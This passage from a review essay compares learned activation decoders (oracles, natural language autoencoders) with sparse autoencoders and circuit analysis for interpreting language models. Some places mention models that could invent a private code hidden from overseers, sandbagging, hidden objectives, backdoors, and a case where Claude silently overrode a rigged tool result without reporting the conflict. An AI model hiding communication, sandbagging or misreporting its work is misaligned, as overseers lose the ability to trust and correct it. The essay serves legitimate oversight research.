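Huang and colleagues freeze the encoder during this stage, so its concepts stay the same while the answering model learns to use them. Half of the training examples are still web text, which limits how much the answering model forgets. They train on 78 of the 80 attributes in SynthSys and hold out gender and age for testing.

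Web text can supply as many examples as needed for the first stage. The second stage also requires little human labour, because a program can run the target model and check its answers for consistency. However, the questions in this stage cover a fixed set of attributes, such as marital status. A program can produce more conversations about these attributes, but a person or another language model has to think of new kinds of question.

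### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a short account for general readers, explains that a natural language autoencoder (NLA) is trained to turn an activation into text and then turn that text back into an activation. If the second activation resembles the first, the text must have carried a lot of information about the first. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic, and Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar one.

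The verbalizer, which turns the activation into text, has the same architecture as the target model. It is prompted to describe a vector's content in four or five short pieces of text, and the activation replaces one token's embedding in that prompt. In the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale the activation to be much longer than a normal embedding. They suspect that the extra length helps the activation pass through the early layers relatively unchanged until it reaches layers that can interpret it, although they did not study this closely.

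The reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. It is a copy of the target model that stops at layer l, the layer the activation came from. It reads the description inside a short fixed prompt, and the researchers take its own activation x at the last token. They then compute the reconstruction as

ĥ = Ax + b

where training sets the matrix A and the vector b. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give a clear account of why this step is there. The state of layer l after reading a description lies in a different region of activation space from the state of the same layer while the target model was reading the original text. The formula maps one region onto the other.

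The two models train together to minimise the average squared error

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

over activations h from a large body of text. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so the error doesn't depend on how long the original was.

An error on its own is hard to interpret, because activations from the same layer have a lot in common. A system that ignored its input and always returned the average activation would already have a fairly low error. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) takes that into account:

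FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so the denominator is the error of a system that always returns h̄. Suppose an NLA has an average error of 0.12 and the variance in the denominator is 0.40. Its FVE is 1 − 0.12/0.40 = 0.70. With the descriptions, the error is 70% lower than it would be if the reconstructor knew nothing about the particular activation. The measure compares vectors rather than claims, as Šekrst and Geld put it, so an FVE of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the statements in the descriptions are true.

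#### The warm start

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that training was unstable if they started from two plain copies of the target model. The verbalizer had never received an activation in place of an embedding, and its descriptions were nonsense. They therefore begin with supervised training, called the warm start, in which another language model writes the descriptions.

Claude Opus 4.5 gets a snippet of text cut off at a random point, with a prompt explaining that a language model has to predict what comes next. Claude has to describe the four or five features that would matter most for the prediction, and what the model must be "thinking about" where the text ends. The prompt lists kinds of feature to consider, such as grammar, genre, style and the direction of a story or argument. The last feature has to describe the very end of the text.

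One snippet, from a history of the arrest of court officials in sixteenth-century Korea, breaks off mid-word at "the Annals of the Jos". Claude writes in its summary that the name of the Joseon dynasty needs to be completed, that the text reads like a formal chronicle, and that an account of a cabinet meeting on the following day should come next. The verbalizer then learns to produce this summary from the target model's activation at "Jos", and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

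Claude never receives the activation, so its summary is a guess about the target model's state based on the text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. They used mostly ordinary prose and few chat transcripts at this stage because they expected this to leave Claude no assistant's personality to speculate about, but they did not study the effect carefully.

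The warm start typically brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, but it can go much higher. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a set of experiments on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, reports 0.61 after a warm start with somewhat shorter summaries. According to the same work, Claude usually writes the summaries for about 500,000 snippets. This would be a huge job for human annotators, but with a language model it takes only computation.

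#### Learning from reconstruction

After the warm start, training no longer uses supplied descriptions. At each step, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation in a batch, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each one.

Improving the reconstructor is a regression problem. Its input is a description and its correct output is a known vector, so the researchers can compute how to change each weight to reduce the error. The verbalizer is harder to improve because its output is text. It either chooses a token or doesn't, so the researchers can't compute how a slight change in that choice would affect the error.

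The verbalizer learns through reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each attempt. For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task. If four descriptions of one activation lead to reconstruction errors of 0.10, 0.14, 0.16 and 0.20, GRPO makes the first two more probable and the last two less probable, with the largest changes for the best and the worst. The verbalizer gradually learns to write descriptions from which the current reconstructor can rebuild activations, while the reconstructor learns to rebuild them more accurately from those descriptions.

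Two models that adapt to each other in this way could invent a private code, as Facebook's negotiating bots did when their score rewarded only the deal. Nothing in the squared error requires English. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while the FVE went up. The main protection after the warm start is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The verbalizer maximises

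reward − β · KL(V ‖ V₀)

where V is the distribution of text that it now writes, V₀ is the distribution it wrote just after the warm start, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A strange string of characters that happens to help the reconstructor would have been very improbable under V₀, so using it is costly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the penalty keeps the descriptions fluent. It also ties them to the style of Claude's summaries, and the short paragraphs with bold headings that Claude wrote survive to the end of training.

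The reward can be the negative squared error, but in practice it is the negative logarithm of the error. The logarithm was introduced to deal with a few extremely long activations, and it became unnecessary once every activation was scaled to length 1. Informal tests suggested that removing the logarithm slowed training but improved the writing at the same fraction of variance explained (FVE).

The text that supplies the activations doesn't need labels either. For the Claude models, about 95% of this text resembles ordinary pretraining text, and the rest comes from transcripts of earlier Claude models. The open NLAs use half chat and half web text. The open NLA for layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B reaches an FVE of 0.752 on its training data, according to its model card, *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av*. The NLAs for the Claude models reach 0.6 to 0.8.

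#### How much of the warm start survives

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* examines what happens to Claude's guesses once reinforcement learning begins. In one run, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", and after the warm start the verbalizer added it to every description. Reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of 780 iterations. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation does not help the reconstructor identify which one to rebuild. Praise of Carthage included in the wording of the summaries took slightly longer to disappear. It was in 9% of descriptions after 100 iterations and 0.6% after 200.

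A third run started from summaries in which Claude had tried to make every statement false. The warm start gave an FVE of only 0.33, compared with 0.61 for normal summaries, but after reinforcement learning the scores were 0.68 and 0.70. Almost all the claims in the descriptions remained false. Claude had usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, and a side experiment suggests that the last part of a description, which deals with that word, matters most for reconstruction. Reinforcement learning therefore removed content that didn't help reconstruction, but did not correct false content. These results come from one small model and 20,000 documents, but they suggest that the warm start affects whether the descriptions are true after reinforcement learning.

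#### Changes to the recipe

The basic NLA gets one activation from one layer. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, repeated the method on Qwen3-8B, with 500 iterations of reinforcement learning on activations from layer 24, and then extended it. Their verbalizer gets activations from 28 layers at the same token, plus a learned weighted average of the layer-24 activations at all earlier tokens. The reconstructor still rebuilds only the layer-24 activation, because Bazzani and Mossing found no benefit in rebuilding others. The verbalizer is therefore rewarded for including information from another layer only if it helps the reconstructor rebuild the layer-24 activation.

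Another version can describe a stretch of text instead of a single token, so that a long transcript can be covered with fewer descriptions. In a quarter of its training examples, the researchers average the activations over a window of 4, 16, 64 or 256 tokens, and the NLA has to describe and rebuild the average.

Bazzani and Mossing also reward truthful descriptions for 50 further iterations at the end of training. A separate language model checks the claims in each description against the text, and the verbalizer gains reward for those that are verifiably true and loses it for those that are verifiably false. They had first tried this throughout training, but the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which lowers the risk of being penalized for a false claim. The judge needs no human labour, but it can check only claims about the text, not claims about what the target model was planning.

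### What each signal rewards

Suppose researchers recorded the activations of the Taboo model with the secret word "smile" while it gave a hint, and used them as training data. To train an oracle, they would need a question such as "What is the secret word?" and its answer, which they would know only because they had planted the secret. A predictive concept decoder would benefit from a concept for smiling if the concept helped it predict the rest of the hint. An NLA would benefit from mentioning smiling if this brought the reconstruction closer to the activation.

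Labelled answers are the most exact of these signals, since the training examples define what counts as correct. But the labels usually describe the text or the world rather than the target model. If the target model takes a false statement to be true, an oracle is rewarded for answering that the statement is false, so it learns to correct the target model's mistakes instead of reporting them. The system-prompt questions are better because they concern an instruction given to the model, though the label still assumes that the model follows it.

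Anyone can check labels based on the target model's observed behaviour by running the model again. These labels can also cover questions that the text doesn't settle, such as what the model has assumed about a user. But a correct prediction of behaviour doesn't show that the decoder found its cause, because a good reader of the same conversation might make that prediction without access to the model's activations.

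Reconstruction is the only one of the three signals that scores a description against the activation itself. It applies to every activation, including those nobody would have known what to ask about. After the warm start it requires no labels or questions, so it is the easiest signal to scale with computation alone. However, the score that a Go program could calculate with little compute was also the goal, whereas an NLA's score rewards any text that helps the reconstructor, whether or not that text is a true description.

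Researchers can combine the training signals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took verbalizers from four points in the training of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 and turned them into activation oracles by training them further on Pan, Chen and Steinhardt's questions. All four did better than a copy of Opus 4.6 trained only on the questions. Karvonen and colleagues use a simpler preparation, in which a model learns to write out the text before an activation. This was often about as good and needed less computation, so the extra complexity of reconstruction is not yet justified, at least for making an oracle.

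## The argument that learned decoders will overtake hand-built tools

Researchers can produce most of a decoder's training data by running programs, with little human labour. Some of them have concluded that decoders will gain from growing computation in the way Sutton described. Jacob Steinhardt makes the case at most length in *Oversight Assistants*. He co-founded Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for understanding AI systems, and he worked on both LatentQA and predictive concept decoders. Anthropic makes the case more briefly in its account of activation oracles. Neither sets it out step by step, but together their reasons amount to this argument:

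1. General methods that use growing computation overtake methods that encode human understanding.
2. Natural-language decoders are general methods of this kind, because researchers can generate their training data automatically.
3. Dictionaries and circuits encode human understanding.
4. Decoders already improve with more training data.

Conclusion: as computation grows, decoders will overtake dictionaries and circuits.

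The claim about general methods is historical, and Sutton's cases support it as a tendency, so it can make the conclusion likely but not certain. The claim that decoders improve with data is empirical, and Karvonen and colleagues found that more examples and more kinds of example both helped. The other two premises are mostly a matter of classification. We can check whether a program can generate a decoder's training data, but whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) encodes human understanding depends on what we count as human understanding.

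The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that the older tools will level off or at least improve more slowly than decoders.

### Assistants trained to understand models

Steinhardt's argument begins with AI oversight in general. People still do most of this oversight, sometimes with a chatbot's help, and he argues that they won't keep up because errors get harder to detect as AI systems improve. He expects general-purpose assistants to become superhuman at oversight only once general AI systems are superhuman, "which is too late". He therefore proposes training specialised assistants that are superhuman at helping people oversee AI models but needn't be exceptional at anything else.

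He expects this to work because AI has improved fastest where training data is plentiful, as in coding and mathematics, and he thinks oversight can have plentiful data too. Many oversight questions are hard to answer but easy to check. Finding a request that makes a coding assistant insert malware may take a long search, but anyone who has found one can run the assistant and inspect the code. If a program does the checking, it can score as many attempts as the researchers can run, and an oversight assistant can learn from the scores.

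One of Steinhardt's examples is describing what makes a neuron fire. A language model writes a description, and another model uses it to predict how strongly the neuron will respond to new text. The closer the predictions are to the neuron's real responses, the higher the description's score. Transluce used these scores to train an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, which then wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, a model probably about ten times larger. Steinhardt calls this direct evidence that skill at oversight can grow separately from general ability.

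A reader asked whether the small model had merely learned to exploit the model that scored it. Steinhardt answered that the score depends on real firing patterns, not a judge's opinion. He conceded that some gaming of the score was probably happening, though the higher-scoring descriptions looked better when he and his colleagues spot-checked them. The result is good evidence for one narrow task, but GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current general-purpose model might well beat the specialised one.

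Huang and colleagues, who include Steinhardt, apply the same idea to activations. Their predictive concept decoder learns by predicting text and behaviour, and they suggest other tasks that a program could score. For example, an assistant could receive a description of a behaviour and choose which neurons to switch off. It would gain reward if the behaviour changed and lose some if unrelated behaviours changed too. They argue that an assistant that succeeds at such a task must have learned something true about the model's internals. That is plausible, but people learn nothing from it until the assistant tells them what it learned, which is one reason their design includes a short list of concepts.

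They also argue that interpretability will have to scale with compute if our understanding is to keep up with more capable models. That is a reason to want a method that scales, but it doesn't make decoders any more likely to succeed.

In a September 2026 talk, *Oversight Foundation Models*, Steinhardt lists questions he would like to ask an assistant, including when a model sandbags (deliberately performs below its ability) and whether it has an objective that it wouldn't admit to. These are much harder than the questions in current training data, such as what tone the model is using, and their answers are harder to check. A reader of *Oversight Assistants* raised this problem, giving the example of sandbagging on safety research. Steinhardt replied that such properties should hopefully reduce to simpler concepts that a program can check, so that an assistant could learn the simple concepts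 and how they combine. His argument that data is plentiful covers only questions with checkable answers, so it applies to these harder questions only if they can be reduced in this way.

### Activation language models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make a related proposal for natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which they regard as an early example of activation language models, models that translate between text and activations in both directions. An NLA's verbalizer turns activations into text and its reconstructor turns text into activations, but both are trained only to rebuild activations. The researchers would like to train each component on many tasks.

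The model might read an activation to answer questions about it, infer characteristics of the user, or predict the result of a patching experiment, in which researchers replace some of a model's activations and observe how its output changes. It might also work in the other direction, turning a description into a probe or a steering vector, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour. Someone could then request a probe for angry users in words, without collecting examples.

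A crude method for writing activations from text already exists. When Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers edited the NLA's description to mention a mouse instead. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to Claude's activation at the line break. When they added it at sufficient strength, the "rabbit" ending disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

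Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that, on an ambitious view, activation language models could become "the primary way interpretability researchers interact with model internals". A researcher might ask which earlier tokens shaped an activation, or what a steering vector would do, and get a sensible answer without running the experiment. Researchers would still have to run many such experiments to train the model and check how often its predictions are right.

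### Why a decoder might read activations better

Supporters give four main reasons, apart from scale, for expecting decoders to do well. One is that the same interface works for any question. The best earlier methods for the Taboo models and two similar tests used procedures of up to four steps, which researchers had tuned by hand for each test. With an oracle, Karvonen and colleagues chose the activations and asked a question. Some of the tuning has moved into the wording of the question, however. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two versions of the question for each test and used the one that worked better on a separate set of prompts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording could raise or lower their own oracles' scores by 10%.

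Language is also more expressive than a fixed list of concepts. A list might include features for a dog, a man and biting without showing who bit whom. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The NLA's descriptions suggested that, well before it replied, Claude had taken the user to be a native speaker of that language. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. An SAE might also have shown a feature for Russian, but the description connected the language to the user, which pointed to the kind of mistake to look for. The researchers say they can't imagine what question to a supervised decoder would have led them there, so this example favours NLAs over oracles as well as over SAEs.

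Another reason is generalisation. A probe detects only the property researchers trained it to detect, while Anthropic hopes that oracles can act as probes "on demand". Karvonen and colleagues tested this with models they had fine-tuned on biographies of 100 invented people. They gave such a model only the words "My name is" and one of the names, then asked an oracle for a fact such as that person's favourite food. The prompt did not contain the answer, and the oracle had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model.

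Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of these questions correctly, compared with 5% for the same models without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The fine-tuned models could answer over 80% of open-ended questions about the people but did little better than chance on yes/no versions of the same questions, so their activations may not have held the facts in a very usable form. The experiment shows that oracles can generalise to new models and new facts, though they are still far from a reliable probe for any property.

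The last reason is that decoders may be able to read information that linear tools miss. Suppose two entries of an activation, x and y, are each either 1 or −1, and the target model represents "yes" by making them equal and "no" by making them different. A linear probe computes

w₁x + w₂y + b

and answers "yes" if the result is positive. The scores for the two "yes" cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2b. So do the scores for the two "no" cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If the probe got all four right, 2b would have to be both positive and negative, so no choice of weights can work. A decoder passes the activation through many nonlinear layers, which can learn to compare x with y.

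Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say only that NLAs may be able to read such information in principle. But if the target model stored x and y for separate purposes and never compared them, a decoder that compared them would be reporting its own conclusion, as in Anthropic's example of the Irish user.

Slava Chalnev offers a more general reason in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, which describes the method he developed independently of the NLA team. He writes that humans did not evolve to read activation vectors, whereas machine-learning models are great at this sort of thing. In his early results, however, the descriptions lost a lot of information, and most were guesses about the surrounding text.

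### Which methods the lesson favours

The argument is weakest in how it classifies methods. It counts decoders as general methods because their training data can be produced automatically, but SAEs can also train on activations from any text, without labels. If automatic training data is enough to make a method general, SAEs are general too.

The difference must then lie in the human assumptions behind a dictionary, mainly that an activation is a sum of a few directions, and in the work of interpreting the features afterwards. The assumption about directions is much less specific than Stockfish's rules about king safety, because it leaves open which concepts the model has. It is closer to convolution, which Sutton accepts. Circuit analysis fits the premise better because people have traditionally grouped the features and tested the explanation themselves, though language models are taking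 over some of this work.

Learned decoders also depend on human judgement. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) suspected that the system-prompt questions in the standard recipe encouraged vague answers and guessing. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the later part. The question had to be hard to answer from the earlier text but plausibly answerable from the model's activations on that text. Replacing the old questions with these improved the oracle more than any of their other changes, with the amount of training held fixed.

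The gain came from an idea about what makes a good question. This is compatible with Sutton's argument, because the idea concerns how to train a decoder, not what activations contain, and a language model wrote the questions. Bauer and colleagues expect the largest future gains to come from a better unsupervised task. Still, like the older tools, decoders improve partly through human ideas, not through computation alone.

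Steinhardt instead contrasts oversight by people with oversight by trained models, and his list of tasks for trained models includes describing features and discovering circuits automatically. His neuron-describing model does the labelling that dictionaries have always needed. By his standard, dictionaries and circuits could also benefit from the bitter lesson, provided that models do the work that people do now. His argument therefore supports automating interpretability more than it supports decoders in particular.

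Companies with quite different methods also cite the bitter lesson in their favor. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* sets out a plan to guide a model's training by understanding what the model is learning. It quotes Sutton's main conclusion and places the plan "on the right side of the Bitter Lesson". The lesson is little help in choosing between methods if all of them can cite it in their favor.

### What "overtake" could mean

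The conclusion comes in three strengths. The weakest is that decoders will need less human effort for each question, and almost all supporters assert it. When Transluce launched in 2024, its founders complained that current methods relied on significant manual labour from researchers. In a summary for general readers, Karvonen and colleagues write that existing techniques need deep expertise and custom tooling for each new question. Anthropic similarly says that the output of SAEs and attribution graphs still needs interpretation. The claim is probably already true for asking a question and getting an answer, but it is less clear for the whole job, because someone also has to check the answer.

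A stronger claim is that decoders will be the best way to read what an activation contains. Steinhardt comes closest to asserting this when he predicts superhuman assistants, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer it as a possibility. Anthropic is more cautious, saying that oracles might not always be the best tool even for questions they can answer. Bauer and colleagues recommend oracles for complex, open-ended questions, such as why a model backtracked in its reasoning, but deny that they are always best. They still think that a general model for reading activations is a promising goal, and that the failures of current oracles are no reason to rule it out. Huang and colleagues suggest that ordinary SAEs may still be the best dictionaries of concepts, even though they trained a rival.

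None of these researchers makes the strongest claim, that decoders will replace mechanistic work altogether. Anthropic calls activation oracles a complementary approach and suggests using them to interpret the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct. Karvonen and colleagues accept that oracles don't let researchers examine mechanisms or test hypotheses by intervening on them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe NLAs as a "powerful complement" to existing techniques, and say NLAs currently can't reveal the algorithms a model implements or how its representations combine across layers.

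One of their cases shows how interpretability tools can work together. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code-running tool they had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which showed features for numbers ending in 91 active while Claude was still reading the problem. The graph also showed that Claude drew on both results when it answered, but more strongly on its own.

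The more ambitious proposals would have models do this checking. Steinhardt's assistants would switch off neurons and test causes themselves, and an activation language model would predict the results of experiments that researchers now run. Both would still learn from mechanistic experiments, so even if they succeeded, they would automate much of that work without making it unnecessary.

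## The case for dictionaries and circuits

The argument for decoders works only if dictionaries and circuits stop improving, or at least improve more slowly than decoders do. Many researchers who build dictionaries and circuits expect neither. They also want more than descriptions of activations, so even if decoders outperformed their methods in the way Sutton described, much of the work would remain.

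### What people build into each method

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn from unlabelled activations, and they improve with scale in a regular way. In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained dictionaries of up to 16 million features on activations from GPT-4. With the number of active features per token held fixed, the reconstruction error followed

L(n) = A · n⁻ᵇ + e

Here n is the size of the dictionary, A and b are positive constants, and e is the error that remains at any size. If b were 0.1, each doubling of the dictionary would cut the part of the error above e by about 7%. Allowing more active features made the curve steeper and lowered e. In the same year, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, and the training loss also fell roughly as a power law in compute.

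Sutton's argument favours methods with curves like these. But the curves measure reconstruction, and even the largest dictionary lost a lot of information. When the OpenAI team passed GPT-4's activations through it, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute.

The engineered part of an SAE is the assumption that an activation is a sum of a few directions, but some of what networks represent has a different shape. In several language models, for example, the days of the week lie around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. A dictionary can cover the circle with several directions, but a reader can't tell from a list of active features that they form a circle. Goodfire, which uses SAEs, accepts that networks contain a lot of curved structure that researchers can't yet describe without substantial effort.

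Decoders have engineered parts too. The prompt used to warm-start a natural language autoencoder (NLA) lists ten kinds of feature that a language model might be tracking, from unclosed parentheses to hedged claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offered the list only as inspiration, but their KL penalty keeps later descriptions close to the ones this prompt produced. They also choose the layer, which can determine what an NLA finds. In one deliberately misaligned model, descriptions from an NLA just below the middle layer mentioned the idea behind the misbehaviour, while those from an NLA two-thirds of the way up did not. Predictive concept decoders go further by building in the SAE's assumption, since their bottleneck is a short list of directions.

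| Method | What people choose | What training finds |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The property, the labelled examples, a single direction as the form of the answer | The direction |
| SAE | A sum of a few directions as the form of the answer, the dictionary's size, the sparsity penalty | The directions |
| Attribution graph | Sparse features in place of each MLP, fixed attention patterns, often the grouping of features | The features, whose weights determine their effects on one another |
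| Activation oracle | The questions, the source of the labels, the point where activations enter | How to turn activations into answers |
| Predictive concept decoder | A sparse linear bottleneck, the number of concepts per token, the attributes to ask about | The concepts, and how to answer from them |
| NLA | The warm-start prompt, the KL penalty, the layer, the length of a description | Descriptions that help to rebuild the activation |

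Sutton wanted to exclude human knowledge of what a program should discover. By that standard, the warm-start prompt is closer to handwritten chess knowledge than sparsity is, because only the prompt names things a model might be thinking about. Supporters of decoders can reply that further training could gradually remove the prompt's influence, whereas the sparsity assumption stays in an SAE however long it trains. The evidence for this reply is mixed. In the experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning soon removed a useless sentence about Carthage but did not correct false claims from the same stage.

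Goodfire's appeal to the bitter lesson concerns guiding a model's training, so it is not really a claim about dictionaries. In its example, a model trains on math problems solved in the voice of a pirate. An SAE divides the resulting changes into features, some for arithmetic and some for pirate speech, so a person could ask to keep only the arithmetic. Simply deleting the pirate directions from each update fails, because the model learns pirate speech another way. Goodfire therefore looks for methods that don't work against the training process. The example suggests that a fixed list of directions is useful for seeing what a model is learning but is a poor way to control that learning.

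### Complete lists and less room to invent

An auditor learns from an activation oracle only what they ask about. Anthropic considers this a disadvantage compared with SAEs, which could in principle break an activation down completely. An auditor looking for a goal that nobody suspects would need that complete breakdown.

NLAs avoid part of this objection because they don't need a question. But each description has fewer than 500 tokens and its text is sampled at random, so two descriptions of the same activation can mention different things. If a description doesn't mention deception, the activation may contain nothing about it, or the verbalizer may have used its limited space for something else. An SAE gives a value for every feature in its dictionary, including the thousands at zero, and the values are always the same for the same activation.

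Dictionaries are also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They estimated that finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with around a billion active features. Finding no active feature for a concept is therefore informative only if the dictionary has a feature for it, and an auditor looking for something unexpected can't easily check that.

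The other advantage of simple tools is that they have less room than a decoder to add their own inferences, which is the worry behind Anthropic's example of the Irish user. They do seem to add fewer, but linear tools can also assemble a conclusion that the model never computed.

Suppose a model represents three clues about a user as d₁, d₂ and d₃, directions of length 1 at right angles to one another. An activation that contains the clues with strengths x₁, x₂ and x₃ is

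h = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃

A probe with the weight vector d₁ + d₂ + d₃ gives this activation the score x₁ + x₂ + x₃. If each strength is either 0 or 1, a threshold of 2.5 makes the probe respond only when all three clues are present. A researcher who had trained the probe to detect Irish users might conclude that the model represents the user as Irish, although the activation encodes only three separate facts.

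An SAE can make a similar mistake if the clues usually occur together. Three features with a strength of 1 each incur a sparsity penalty of 3λ. One feature pointing in the combined direction can rebuild the same activation with a strength of √3, which reduces the penalty to about 1.73λ. Training then favours a feature for the combination even if the model never uses it as a unit.

When people or language models label an SAE's features, they can also invent meaning that the features don't support. But a researcher can check a label against the feature's activity on new text, whereas a verbalizer offers no intermediate step to check.

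Mechanistic tools may also find things that a decoder can't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Mechanistic techniques might detect the trigger even though the model can't state it, and a verbalizer built from that model might share the limitation. They call this concern speculative and say it hasn't been a barrier in their audits so far. Decoders, in turn, may pick up information stored in nonlinear form that mechanistic tools miss.

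### Results that count against dictionaries

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results for SAEs. The team wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations did this almost perfectly. Probes limited to a few SAE features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar requests. The team then made SAE research a lower priority.

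In defense of SAEs, this tested a property the researchers already knew about and had labels for, which is where a probe should be strongest. But the result still counts against the team's hope that SAE features would be closer to the model's own concepts, and that a classifier built from them would therefore handle new kinds of request better.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then was scored on how well it could use the description to tell passages with the tokens that activated the feature marked from passages with other tokens marked. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped.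 Both were well above the scores for a control that gave a word a new random embedding each time it appeared.

It sounds as if the SAEs had found meaning in noise, but there is a more modest explanation. A random network still carries forward information about which token it is reading. An SAE can therefore find a feature for a single word, and such a feature is very easy to describe. To test how specific the features were, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each one's activity was spread over different tokens:

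H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token i. A feature active only on "London" has an H of 0, while one equally active on eight tokens has an H of 3. In the trained models, H rose in the later layers, as expected if the features were becoming more abstract. The random models' features tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens. SAEs therefore did find something extra in the trained models, but the usual scores did not show it.

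Braun, Taylor and colleagues warned in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) that SAEs may learn more about the structure of the data than about the network's computation. Training an SAE to reconstruct activations favors features that account for a large part of the activation, whether or not the rest of the model uses them. Braun and colleagues therefore fed the SAE's reconstruction into the remaining layers and trained the SAE to keep the model's output unchanged, while retaining the sparsity penalty.

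On GPT-2 small, an ordinary SAE needed about 69 active features per token to keep the model's loss within 0.145 of its original value, while one trained on the model's output needed 28. Giving the ordinary SAE twice as much data, or a dictionary two-thirds larger, made no noticeable difference. Here the training objective mattered much more than scale, though the range of scales tested was narrow compared with OpenAI's scaling study, so the result doesn't contradict the power law.

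With the new score, the model could reach the same output through different computations from its usual ones, and two training runs that differed only in random seed found quite different features. Braun and colleagues largely fixed this by also penalising changes to the activations in later layers, which brought the number of active features to 37. Training on outputs took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary SAE training.

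To keep improving a method, researchers need a reliable way to tell better versions from worse ones, and SAE research has had trouble with this too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six evaluations from SAEBench, the standard test suite. Two of them judge an SAE by the effect of deleting selected features. One tests whether deleting the features for one profession harms a probe for that profession more than probes for other professions. When the tests deleted 500 features, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

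Chanin also compared four versions of one design, each trained from three random seeds. Only seven of 34 scores clearly separated the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other scores, a different version scored best with each seed. A team that ran these tests only once could easily adopt a change that had no effect.

The audit also suggests that using more datasets could improve the tests, since the most reliable evaluation of concepts used 113 where an older version used five. But at present, reconstruction is the score that rises most dependably with scale, and Braun and colleagues give good reasons not to treat it as the goal. The scaling laws therefore support dictionaries less strongly than they first appear to.

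### Algorithms and causes

Even a perfect description of an activation may not explain how the model produced it. After a model adds 36 and 59, a decoder might correctly describe the activation as representing 95, but many procedures give that answer. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs to trace this sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found one pathway that estimated the size of the answer and another that computed its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described the standard method of carrying the one.

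A decoder that answered questions about a model's method could make the same mistake, because it also learned from text in which people explain sums that way. Training the decoder on experimental results might help, but someone would still have to run the experiments.

Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) is the most complete defence of studying mechanisms. Its goal is to fully understand how neural networks work, which Gao compares to using a debugger. A programmer can look for a fault by printing a few values at a time, but each gives little information and the picture is often misleading. A debugger can show at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks this kind of understanding matters most for questions that a model's behaviour can't settle, such as whether it is scheming.

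His other reason concerns future systems. Developers who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working. A decoder provides this knowledge only if people can learn something general from its answers.

Gao also argues that progress towards full understanding is measurable. Researchers can test an explanation of a feature by using it alone to predict the feature's activity, then replacing the real values in the model with the predictions. If the model still performs well, the explanation captured what mattered. They can test a circuit by disabling everything outside it and checking whether the model still does the task. Gao says every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests devised so far, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He takes this as a sign that there is plenty of room to improve, though it also shows how far the programme is from its goal.

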